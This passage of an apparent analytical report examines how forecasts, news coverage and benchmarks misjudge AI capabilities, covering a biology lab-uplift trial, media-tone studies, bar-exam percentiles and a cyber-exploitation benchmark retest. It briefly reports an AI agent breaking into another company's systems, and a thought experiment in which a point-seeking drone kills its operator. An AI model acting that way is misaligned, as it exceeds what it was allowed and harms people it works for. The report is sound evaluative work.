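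In relative terms, the virologists expected less help from AI than the superforecasters did. Their median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, from 30% to 40%, while the superforecasters' imply that it would double. The trial's pooled estimate for the three core tasks was also an increase of about a third (1.32 times, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35). The match may well be luck, given that range, and a ratio of two medians isn't a forecast that any one virologist made. Even so, much of the virologists' error seems to have come from expecting beginners to do far better without AI than they did.

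Hong and colleagues, who designed the trial, had also expected a larger effect. When deciding how many participants they needed, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They point out that forecasters tend to overestimate effects in social science studies, and the economists and machine-learning researchers who predicted the result of METR's programming trial also overestimated the effect. Some of the overestimation may therefore reflect how people predict experimental results on any subject.

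The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after they learned the trial results. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

The original 0.3% is surprisingly low given the institute's earlier study. Experts in that study had said the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI passed the virology test, and o3 had already passed it by the time of the second survey. The participants weren't the same, and the second survey defined an outbreak slightly more broadly, but that should have raised the estimate. A likelier explanation is that the earlier experts had to imagine AI reaching this level by early 2026, when most of them expected it after 2030. They may have pictured AI advancing much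 faster in every respect, including in practical laboratory help. A legislator who now quotes 1.5% as experts' estimate of the risk is quoting their answer to a hypothetical question, and forecasters asked after AI had passed the test gave a much lower figure.

### Why the errors went in opposite directions

Both mistakes could come from the belief that a chatbot's test scores reflect how much it helps people in practice, though neither survey tested this explanation. A biologist who doubts that a chatbot could be much use in the laboratory will expect it to do badly on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. After learning that it beat the virologists, the same biologist would naturally expect beginners who use it to do well too. The o3 result was public before the second survey, so some participants may have reasoned this way.

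Experts write the questions in a test like the VCT and include the technical detail a model needs, whereas a beginner in the trial has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask and recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain much of the gap. Poor elicitation may also have contributed, since 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph, although people who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells.

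Zhang and colleagues tested beginners on questions instead of laboratory work. They asked 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments to answer questions from eight biology benchmarks, with or without AI, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. On the VCT, beginners scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts. On most of the benchmarks for which there were figures, the best model working alone scored higher than beginners using AI, so the beginners' involvement lowered the scores.

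The headline result was that beginners with AI were "4.16× more accurate". *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure and suggests that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work, which seems right on the available evidence. However, 4.16 is a ratio of odds, which makes the gain look bigger. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. People were also overconfident. Those with AI who said they were 100% sure were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it.

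AI made no clear difference on one benchmark, where both groups received the published scientific paper that the task was based on. People without AI scored 58.2%, and people with it scored 53.4%. A mistake in the instructions makes this result less reliable, but one would expect it if much of AI's help is in finding the right source. The uplift a study finds depends partly on what it gives the people without AI.

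AI helped beginners a lot with tasks on a screen, but the trial detected little or no benefit in the laboratory. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, think this barrier is overrated. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but needs years to develop the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They argue that treating these as one skill makes the whole barrier look harder to cross than it is.

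The trial gives them some support. Hong and colleagues had expected growing human cells to be hard because it requires careful handling and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, but more than half of the people without AI succeeded. Far fewer succeeded at assembling DNA, which requires planning as well as dexterity.

### Bad advice and better models

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out what went wrong with the DNA task. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable way to join them, which is computer work that AI should have helped with.

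In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct pieces, but only 12 of them made the correct plasmids. This looked like a failure of hands-on skill, but many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues instead counted the pieces people used in their last attempt. Only 33 had used the right ones, and four of those had chosen a method that couldn't work. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did (41%).

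The difference matters for anyone using the trial to judge future systems. A better chatbot might help people who failed because the chatbot told them to use the wrong DNA, but it wouldn't much help people who failed because their hands were clumsy. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes, twice the actual number.

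That is close to a best case. As Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the lab, so those who chose the wrong ones might have failed even with the right pieces. The 41% also concerns only one task, and anyone making a virus would have to succeed at the others too. The Jia and Rodriguez papers share an author and an employer, SecureBio, so they don't confirm each other fully independently, although researchers at the think tank RAND also worked on the reanalysis.

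Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect new trials could show more uplift. Someone who cites the 2025 trial as proof that AI can't help beginners in a laboratory may therefore understate what newer models can do.

The newer models still often make mistakes on harder versions of this work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark for planning DNA assembly, requires a complete plan that someone could carry out. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that required it to develop a protocol, and it failed 14 of the 50 on all ten attempts. The failures were mostly near misses, such as leaving out a check that an experienced biologist would make automatically. An expert could catch such an error, but a beginner might waste a week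 because of it. The benchmark is consistent with the reanalysis, because choosing pieces from a short list is easier than writing a whole plan.

No repeat of the trial with current models appears to have been published. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' second survey expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks if someone ran the trial again in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made those predictions just after learning that they had been too optimistic about 2025, and before the reanalysis showed how often wrong advice had been the problem, so they could easily have overcorrected.

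Developers are releasing models on less evidence than the 2025 trial provided. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small study in which beginners wrote plans for reconstructing a virus with help from either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, another developer's model. The comparison is a sensible way to estimate marginal capability, but nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage. A reviewer can learn from such a study which model helps people write better plans, but not whether the plans would work, and the 2025 trial is a reason not to guess.

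### Forecasts of AI progress outside biology

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered a wider range of subjects. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts predicted developments in AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

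Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The institute looked at the probabilities they had given to the outcomes that occurred. Domain experts had given the result on MATH (competition mathematics) a 21.4% chance, and superforecasters 9.3%. The figures were 25% and 7.2% for MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), and 43.5% and 20.1% for QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%, the lowest figures for any of the four questions. Across all four, the experts' average was 24.6% and the superforecasters' was 9.7%.

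All four misses were forecasts of what AI would do up to three years later, and the scores are not evidence that the participants were wrong about the systems of 2022.

The four questions also provide less evidence than four independent ones would. Language models improved faster than people expected, which was enough to make the forecasts on all four inaccurate. A 20% forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens, although 2.3% is harder to defend.

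The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply sceptical about new technology. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it was, and they expected companies to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts on their own subjects were about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individually they didn't beat a simple rule that nothing would change. That rule does well when most of the questions are about slow trends and unlikely events, but it would have done very badly on AI benchmarks.

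The superforecasters expected less than the experts both times. Their 2022 tournament forecasts of AI progress were less accurate than the experts', but their 2025 forecasts of how many beginners would succeed in the laboratory trial were more accurate. It's hard to tell from these results who understands AI better. A regulator choosing between two advisers would learn more by asking what each thinks a given system can do today, and then testing the system, than by comparing their records on questions like these.

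## Studies of how news and academic articles describe AI

An official who can't test an AI system will usually have to read about it, often in a newspaper. Researchers have counted many things in newspaper coverage of AI, including its tone, the people reporters quote and the metaphors they use. None of these researchers appears to have sampled articles and checked whether their claims about what AI can do were true. Their work is more useful for understanding where readers' errors might come from than for estimating how many errors reporters make.

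### Tone and sources

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained graduate students recorded whether each article mentioned benefits or costs, whom it quoted, and whether it contained hype or disappointment rhetoric. Hype rhetoric meant grandiose expectations, such as comparisons with the mastery of fire. Disappointment rhetoric meant statements that AI had fallen short of earlier expectations. Agreement among the students was generally above 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

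Most articles contained neither hype nor disappointment, and disappointment was considerably more common than hype. Hype was usually a sentence or two linked to someone with a stake in the product, while some articles had disappointment in the headline. Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46% of the articles and less prominent in 37%. They were more prominent in 58% of the Wall Street Journal's articles but only 29% of the Washington Post's.

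The choice of sources made an even larger difference. Vicsek and colleagues counted sources as invested if they had a stake in the AI product under discussion, and this included university researchers describing their own systems.

| People quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
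| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Articles that quote only developers may be positive for other reasons. A short report on a product launch, for example, is likely to quote only the company and to cover something the product does well. Reporters could also supply the criticism themselves. When New York Times reporters quoted only invested people, 38% of the articles still emphasised costs, compared with 7% at the Wall Street Journal.

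João Magalhães and Rik Smit also found less hype than critics of the press allege. They studied AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, reporters treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, and all three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães thinks this coverage still served the interests of large technology companies. This is plausible because calling a technology inevitable assumes that it works or soon will. A reporter can therefore criticise a company harshly while accepting its account of what the product can do.

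Others think reporters are much too trusting. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen argued in 2024 that industry tends to lead the coverage and that reporters often take claims about AI's abilities at face value. One of the studies behind this view, from 2018, found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford, says in Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* that reporters accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny and concentrate on big releases, while underestimating the effects AI already has. In the same article, Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, says the coverage lacks follow-up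 reporting on whether the product worked.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. According to the table, 167 of the 208 articles (80%) quoted someone invested in the product, so even restrained coverage relied heavily on industry sources. Nielsen's evidence is also mostly older. More importantly, it shows who supplied the stories and how positive they were. Neither he nor Simon counts how many claims reporters repeated without checking, or how many of those were false.

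### Why tone is a poor guide to accuracy

An article's tone doesn't show whether it is accurate, and a single category of tone can combine opposite views of what a system can do. The costs that Vicsek and colleagues recorded included the shortcomings of AI, which came up in 53% of articles, and surveillance or privacy, which came up in 20%. Suppose one reporter complains that facial recognition keeps misidentifying people, and another that it can identify everyone in a crowd. Both articles would count as emphasising costs, although the first reporter thinks the system is weak and the second thinks it is powerful. A finding that coverage of AI has become more negative therefore doesn't show whether reporters now think the systems are less capable or more capable.

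Cautious coverage can also lead readers to underestimate AI. Some of the articles from 2021 and 2022 advised readers to expect small, gradual improvements, and the few that mentioned superintelligence tended to criticise the idea as unrealistic. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the sample ended. Vicsek says in *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future as much as the technology* (Corvinus University of Budapest, 2026) that generative AI was mature well before 2022 but that the press paid it limited attention. If that is right, someone could have read three leading American newspapers daily, found nothing false in them, and still underestimated the systems of the time. A researcher who codes only published articles can't detect this kind of understatement.

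The tone of AI coverage also varies by region. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 other articles from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two language models judge each article's tone and infer the moral of the story. An article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative in North America, against 13% to 15% in the other regions. But the North American outlets' other articles had a 41% chance of being negative, so their coverage of AI was less negative than their coverage of other subjects.

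North American articles were also more likely to have a cautionary moral, by 15.1 percentage points. The gap shrank to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman accounted for tone. Warnings about AI in American newspapers therefore partly reflect how those papers write about the world in general. An official in Washington who judges AI's dangers by these warnings would need to allow for this, as would an official in Beijing or Dubai who found the local coverage reassuring.

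### How old the samples are

None of these studies describes how reporters cover the AI systems of late 2026. Vicsek and colleagues coded only articles published before ChatGPT's release, and the sample from the three countries ends in September 2023. Even Piper and Pearman's study, published in October 2026, covers articles only up to September 2024.

The latest samples end in July 2025. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from the preceding year, of which 18.3% were positive, 5.1% were negative and most of the rest were neutral. This looks more favourable than Piper and Pearman's result, but a headline has less room for criticism than an article, and the two studies used different sources. JRC (2025), a report from the European Commission's research service, covers 293,729 articles on generative AI from mainstream European media, starting in January 2022. No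 published samples appear to reach 2026, so they miss all reporting on Anthropic's Mythos models and on classified government systems.

*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, a 2026 study of 18,032 articles from 2022 to 2024, found that 45.5% of articles mainly about language models presented the technology as an agent that does things, and 8.8% went further and attributed humanlike thinking to it. Counting such metaphors does not separate overstatements from accurate descriptions, because the same words can be an overstatement in one year and accurate in another. To write that a chatbot "decided to investigate" would have been misleading in 2022, when it could only answer the message it was given. The same phrase is reasonable shorthand for a 2026 agent that chooses its own steps and works through them for hours.

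The study also found that 82.5% of the articles about language models mentioned ChatGPT, while 2.5% mentioned Claude. Readers who get their idea of AI from the news therefore get it mostly from one product, and many will base it on whichever version was in the news when they last paid attention.

### The nearest thing to an error count

Counting errors requires checking claims one at a time. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) manually checked 100 newspaper articles that software had labelled as AI-written and 100 that it had labelled as human-written for fabricated quotes, wrong statistics and similar faults. It found at least one such fault in 41% of the articles labelled AI-written and 5% of those labelled human-written. Researchers could apply the same method to claims about what AI can do, though checking those claims against tests would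 take more work than looking up quotations.

For academic writing, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, come closest to an error count. They checked whether people who research AI in government keep different kinds of system apart. Their classification has five kinds:

- hand-coded systems, whose rules people write
- glass-box systems, which learn rules that experts can inspect
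- black-box systems, which learn rules that even experts can't meaningfully inspect
- general-purpose systems, such as ChatGPT
- agentic systems, which pursue goals over many steps

The researchers took the most cited papers on AI from each year between 2019 and 2025 in journals of public administration and digital government. They removed papers that only used AI as a research tool or weren't really about it, which left 91. A language model drafted a list of each paper's main claims. One of the researchers then read the paper, corrected the list and decided which kind of system each claim was about. They counted a paper as imprecise if at least one claim involved a mismatch that mattered to the argument.

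By this rule, 31% of the papers used one kind of system to explain why the research was needed and then studied another. Such a paper might open with the dangers of an opaque risk score and then examine a benefits calculator that applies written rules. In 41%, the researchers drew at least one conclusion broader than the system they studied could support. In 55%, they gave too little detail to tell what kind of system it was. Gringras and Salahshoor's audit found a similar pattern in papers that test language models.

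The coding is less well tested than the newspaper study's. All the researchers coded the same ten papers as a pilot, but after that one person coded each paper, and the researchers give no figure for agreement between coders. A second researcher reviewed the 148 claims that the first coder had flagged and kept 128. Rystrøm and colleagues regard their rates as conservative because the reviewer could remove flags but not add any. The rates do leave out errors the first coder missed, but the reviewer also knew that a colleague had already found fault with each claim, which may have made it easier to agree.

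These figures do not measure the share of experts who misjudge AI. Rystrøm and colleagues looked at differences that affect transparency, accountability and similar values, only some of which concern what a system can do. One careless sentence was enough for an otherwise careful paper to be counted as going beyond its evidence, and a conclusion that does so can still be true. The sample also consists of influential academics, not the officials who might read their work.

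The figures don't separate overstatement from understatement either, although the examples include both. Rystrøm and colleagues criticise a 2025 paper for listing adaptability and the ability to manage complex tasks as features of AI without saying which systems have them. An official who applied that list to a rule-based benefits calculator would credit it with abilities it lacks. Rystrøm and colleagues also observe that papers often list large amounts of good data as a requirement for training AI. An official who believed those papers might wrongly conclude that a small agency without such data couldn't use AI, when it could buy a general-purpose model instead of training one.

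Only 11 of the 91 papers studied general-purpose systems, and none studied agents, partly because recent papers have had less time to collect citations. Still, an official looking for guidance on AI agents in the field's best-known work would mostly find conclusions about older systems, many of them phrased as conclusions about AI in general.

### Two overstatements

In 2023 news organisations around the world reported a thought experiment as a test run by the US Air Force. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had described it as a simulated test in a talk at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that May. In his account, an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites, and it killed its human operator, who was keeping it from earning points by telling it not to strike. The news reports appeared after the society published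 a summary of the talk. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

Reporters had a senior, named source with direct responsibility for the subject, which is more than many AI stories have, but they didn't have the system's name, the date of the test or a witness. Asking for any of these would probably have exposed the mistake. A thought experiment can show that a badly chosen goal might lead to trouble, but it isn't evidence of what any drone can do. The correction established that the Air Force hadn't run the test, but it isn't evidence of safety, and Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible.

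Companies also make claims that turn out to be wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Olson (2025) explained in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had found answers that were already on the internet. Weil's post has since disappeared. The model had shown a useful ability to search the mathematical literature, but Weil credited it with solving the problems itself.

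### Claims that AI can't do something

A reader who followed the Erdős episode might have concluded that language models can only repeat what people have already written. Two months later, *Common Misunderstandings About AI in 2025* (Ostrovsky, 2025) listed the belief that AI can't create new knowledge as a misunderstanding. The counterexample came from Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, who published a graph theory paper in 2013 that left several questions open. He and some graduate students later answered all but one of them. More than a decade afterwards, he gave the remaining problem to a system built on GPT-5, which solved it in two days. This result refutes the claim that no model can do original mathematics, though it doesn't show how often models can do it.

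Reporters can also mistake something a product didn't do for something it can't do. In January 2026, hours after the US military captured Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT told a user that it hadn't happened. Wired called this "expected behavior", because the training data for that version of the model ended in September 2024. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they* disputes this explanation, because the chatbots could search for the news but didn't always do it. If the end of the training data were the limit, their answers would have been consistently out of date, and researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found that they weren't.

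The distinction matters to an agency deciding whether to use a chatbot. If the product can't find recent information, the agency should buy something else. If it can but often doesn't, better instructions or a different setting might fix this, and staff will have to check whether the chatbot searched.

Academic titles can create the same impression. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (published in November 2025) tested, among other things, whether models could acknowledge that somebody believes something false. According to Nature Asia (2025), accuracy on statements about a third person's beliefs fell by 15.5% in models released before May 2024 and by 1.6% in newer ones. Models had more trouble when the false belief was the user's own, so the title isn't wrong. But a reporter who read only the title would miss that newer models had almost stopped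 making the mistake with a third person's beliefs.

### One story, line by line

In their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a checklist of 18 recurring pitfalls in news stories about AI, such as treating company spokespeople as neutral and reporting an accuracy figure without explaining it. To compile it, they analysed more than 50 articles from five publications. They identified 19 problems in a 2019 New York Times feature about Bakpax, an educational product. The reporter relied almost entirely on people from the company, which shut the product down in 2022.

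The list is meant to catch hype, but much of it applies equally well to stories that play AI down. For example, TechRadar's *AI can write emails and summarize meetings* tells readers what AI "still can't do in 2026". The headline may be an instance of pitfall 8, a false claim about what an AI tool can do. The introduction makes the much weaker claim that AI "might still struggle with" some things.

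The first item is that AI can't admit it doesn't know something. The writer says that chatbots make things up because they work by predicting the next word, and that no future update will fix this. The claim about future updates is an example of pitfall 7, unjustified claims about future progress. Kapoor and Narayanan had optimistic predictions in mind, but a prediction that a fault is permanent needs evidence too. The advice to check a chatbot's answers is sound, but it would be just as sound if chatbots admitted ignorance nine times out of ten. The writer gives no figure for how often they do.

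The article next claims that AI can't count. The writer asked chatbots how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry" and got mixed results, which don't show that AI can't do the task. Pitfall 17 is reporting performance without the necessary caveats, and here a reader would need to know which models the writer tried, how often, and with what wording. The writer correctly explains that language models process text in chunks instead of letter by letter, but this is only a reason to expect mistakes. The article opens by saying that AI can write code, and one line of code can count the letters in any word.

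The third claim is that AI can't replace a therapist, partly because it can't assess risk as a trained professional would. This is an example of Kapoor and Narayanan's pitfall 4, loose comparison with human skills. Supporting the comparison would require a study in which therapists and a particular chatbot assessed the same cases, but the article cites only unnamed experts. Some of its other reasons, such as the lack of professional accountability, are better. They concern whether a chatbot should do the job, and would still apply if it assessed risk perfectly.

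The writer then says that AI can't understand lived experience. This is what Kapoor and Narayanan call a non-falsifiable claim, because no test result would settle it. An official can safely ignore it when deciding what a system can do.

The last item on TechRadar's list is that AI can't update its knowledge in real time. This confuses the model with the product, much as Wired did, and none of the 18 pitfalls quite covers that mistake. TechRadar is right, though, that users can't count on an answer being current.

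The checklist has also become dated. Pitfall 1 is describing AI systems as acting without human supervision, or implying that they may soon be able to. Avoiding such descriptions was good advice when Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the checklist in 2022, but a reporter who followed it strictly in July 2026 could not have written that OpenAI's agent had broken into another company's systems.

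## Repeat tests of the same system

When researchers have retested an AI system, or reworked the data behind a claim about it, they have sometimes got a much lower figure and sometimes a much higher one. A reviewer who trusts the first figure, perhaps because they distrust press coverage and prefer test scores, can therefore err in either direction. These cases are evidence about tests and the people who publish them, but they don't show how often a misleading score causes a regulator or reporter to misjudge a system.

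### What a benchmark score is evidence of

A benchmark has construct validity if a high score is good evidence of the ability its designers wanted to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity. The Oxford-led team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and a keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out papers that didn't fit the criteria, then 29 specialists reviewed the remaining 522 and kept 445.

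Almost every paper had at least one weakness. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers usually couldn't tell whether one model's lead over another was more than luck. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability. About a fifth didn't define that ability, and 48% of the definitions that designers did offer were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and more than a quarter relied at least partly on questions that happened to be easy to obtain.

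Some of these faults inflate scores and others depress them. Questions borrowed from a mathematics exam that bans calculators use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model that does well on them may still fail with awkward numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a strict format, such as a particular computer-readable layout, and a model that gives the right answer in the wrong format loses the mark. A reviewer who knows only that a benchmark is flawed therefore can't tell whether to adjust the score up or down.

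The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which a reviewer may well see in a product announcement.

In *AI Capabilities May Be Overhyped on Bogus Benchmarks, Study Finds*, Gizmodo told readers that AI models are "dumber than you think". The review it covered couldn't have shown this, because Bean and colleagues didn't retest any models. Gizmodo's main example was GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues called it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. They objected mainly to treating a good score as proof of logical reasoning in general.

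### When the questions are new

Gizmodo also reported that models did significantly worse on a new set of questions, a result from an earlier experiment that Bean and colleagues had cited. The experiment, reported in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), tested whether models had learned to solve the GSM8K problems or had partly memorised them. Popular test questions circulate online and can end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination.

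The researchers had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from language models, and kept the problems private. They then checked that the new problems weren't harder than the old ones. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Other people saw four old problems and one new one and tried to pick out the new one. They were right 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

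The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had partly memorised those problems. But the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about equally well on both sets. Even the models whose scores dropped could do much of the mathematics. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

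Some models' scores fell on fresh questions, so their published scores slightly overstated their abilities. A reader who knew only about the drop would have underestimated the leading models, whose scores barely fell. Bean and colleagues and Gizmodo both mentioned the drop without that exception.

### One bar exam score and four percentiles

A claim about a system can also become weaker even if the system's score stays the same. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, scoring in the top 10% of test-takers. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, from Illinois Tech, the university of one of the researchers behind the test, also put it in the 90th percentile.

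GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400. A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so it depends on which group is used. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to work out which group the claim was based on. The exam's administrators publish no official percentiles, and OpenAI didn't explain its calculation. But the claimed percentile roughly matches a chart for people who took the Illinois bar exam in February 2019, when a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

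Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so GPT-4 scored about 34 points above the February median but only 16 above the July median. Martínez estimated its percentile against three other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | – | – |
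| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last drop in the whole-exam column comes from comparing GPT-4 only with candidates who passed. If GPT-4 scored higher than 62 of every 100 first-time candidates, the other 38 scored higher than GPT-4, and all of them passed because GPT-4's score was a pass. If 70 of the 100 passed, then 38 of those 70, or 54%, did better than GPT-4, which puts it at about the 46th percentile of those who passed. Martínez reports the 45th percentile in the detailed results and the 48th in the abstract.

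These are estimates too, because Martínez had to assume that scores follow a bell curve. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who made the original calculation reject his conclusion. He reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how they had graded its essays, so the score of 298 may be wrong too.

The right comparison depends on what the reviewer needs to know. A state deciding whether a chatbot may give legal advice would want to compare it with people who passed, and would probably care more about essays than multiple choice. Someone who only wants to know whether GPT-4 could pass doesn't need a percentile. GPT-4 did about as well overall as the middle of the group that passed, and its predecessor had scored below the 10th percentile, so the re-analysis doesn't show that GPT-4 was bad at the exam.

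Comparisons between models have the same weakness. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan says that developers' specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct but that their headline comparisons often mislead. For example, when Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model's scores with those OpenAI had published for GPT-4 a year earlier. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks that had results for both. Yet Chan, who also used the models, thought Opus was probably slightly better.

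### How testers get higher scores

Scores often rise when the second tester is better at elicitation, the work of getting a system to show its full ability. A well-documented early example is a retest by Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software. The original test was CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark Meta published in 2024 that includes finding and exploiting flaws in small programs. Meta's researchers found that no model did very well and concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

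Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Project Zero, thought Meta's method made the tasks unrealistically difficult. They reran two groups of tasks with a system called Naptime, which changed the conditions in several ways.

They started with the prompt. Meta's version gave the model a program's source code and asked for an input that would break it, with no reasoning in the answer, whereas Naptime let the model reason at length. Neither prompt included the fact that the task involved exploiting a flaw in how the program used memory. Adding one sentence instructing the model to find and exploit a vulnerability raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 (out of 1) when it had 20 attempts.

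Next, Glazunov and Brand gave the model tools that a human researcher would expect to have. It could look up parts of the code, run its own short programs to do calculations, and use a debugger to watch what happened when it tried an input. A model that narrowly missed could then find the error and correct it, whereas under Meta's method it would have failed.

They also allowed more attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* tries is

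1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that succeeds 5% of the time will succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 64% of the time. In practice the gain depends on the mix of tasks, because repeated attempts don't help with tasks the model can't do at all. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, which was easy with Naptime because it could check automatically whether an input had worked. An attacker who can test inputs freely can benefit from the best of 20 attempts. A patient who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis usually can't tell which of 20 answers is right, so the one-attempt score is a better guide to the patient's risk.

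The final factor is the computing budget, which covers the number of attempts and how long each may last. Naptime normally allowed up to 16 steps per attempt. On the harder group of tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 with 20 attempts at that limit. Doubling the number of attempts raised its score to 0.68, while doubling the number of steps per attempt raised it to 0.76. Both changes doubled the maximum total to 640 steps, so how a tester divides the budget can matter as well as its size. Even on a test of school arithmetic, Zhang and colleagues found that the default cap on answer length cut some models off before they had finished reasoning, so they roughly quadrupled the cap.

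This table shows the scores on the easier group of tasks, which required exploiting a flaw called a buffer overflow.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

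Meta had reported 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo, so the final score was 20 times as high. Reasoning and tools made most of the difference, since extra attempts alone raised the score only to 0.20. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, hardly benefited from Naptime. Glazunov and Brand think smaller models struggle to use several tools in sequence and would probably do better with a simpler set-up. A low score with good tools can therefore still understate what a weak model can do.

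Extra attempts can also raise a score without revealing much ability. The benchmark gave half marks for an input whose length fell within a narrow range, and every success with Meta's prompt was a partial solution of this kind. The GPT models varied their answers more than the Gemini models did, so they hit the range more often.

### When better elicitation overshoots

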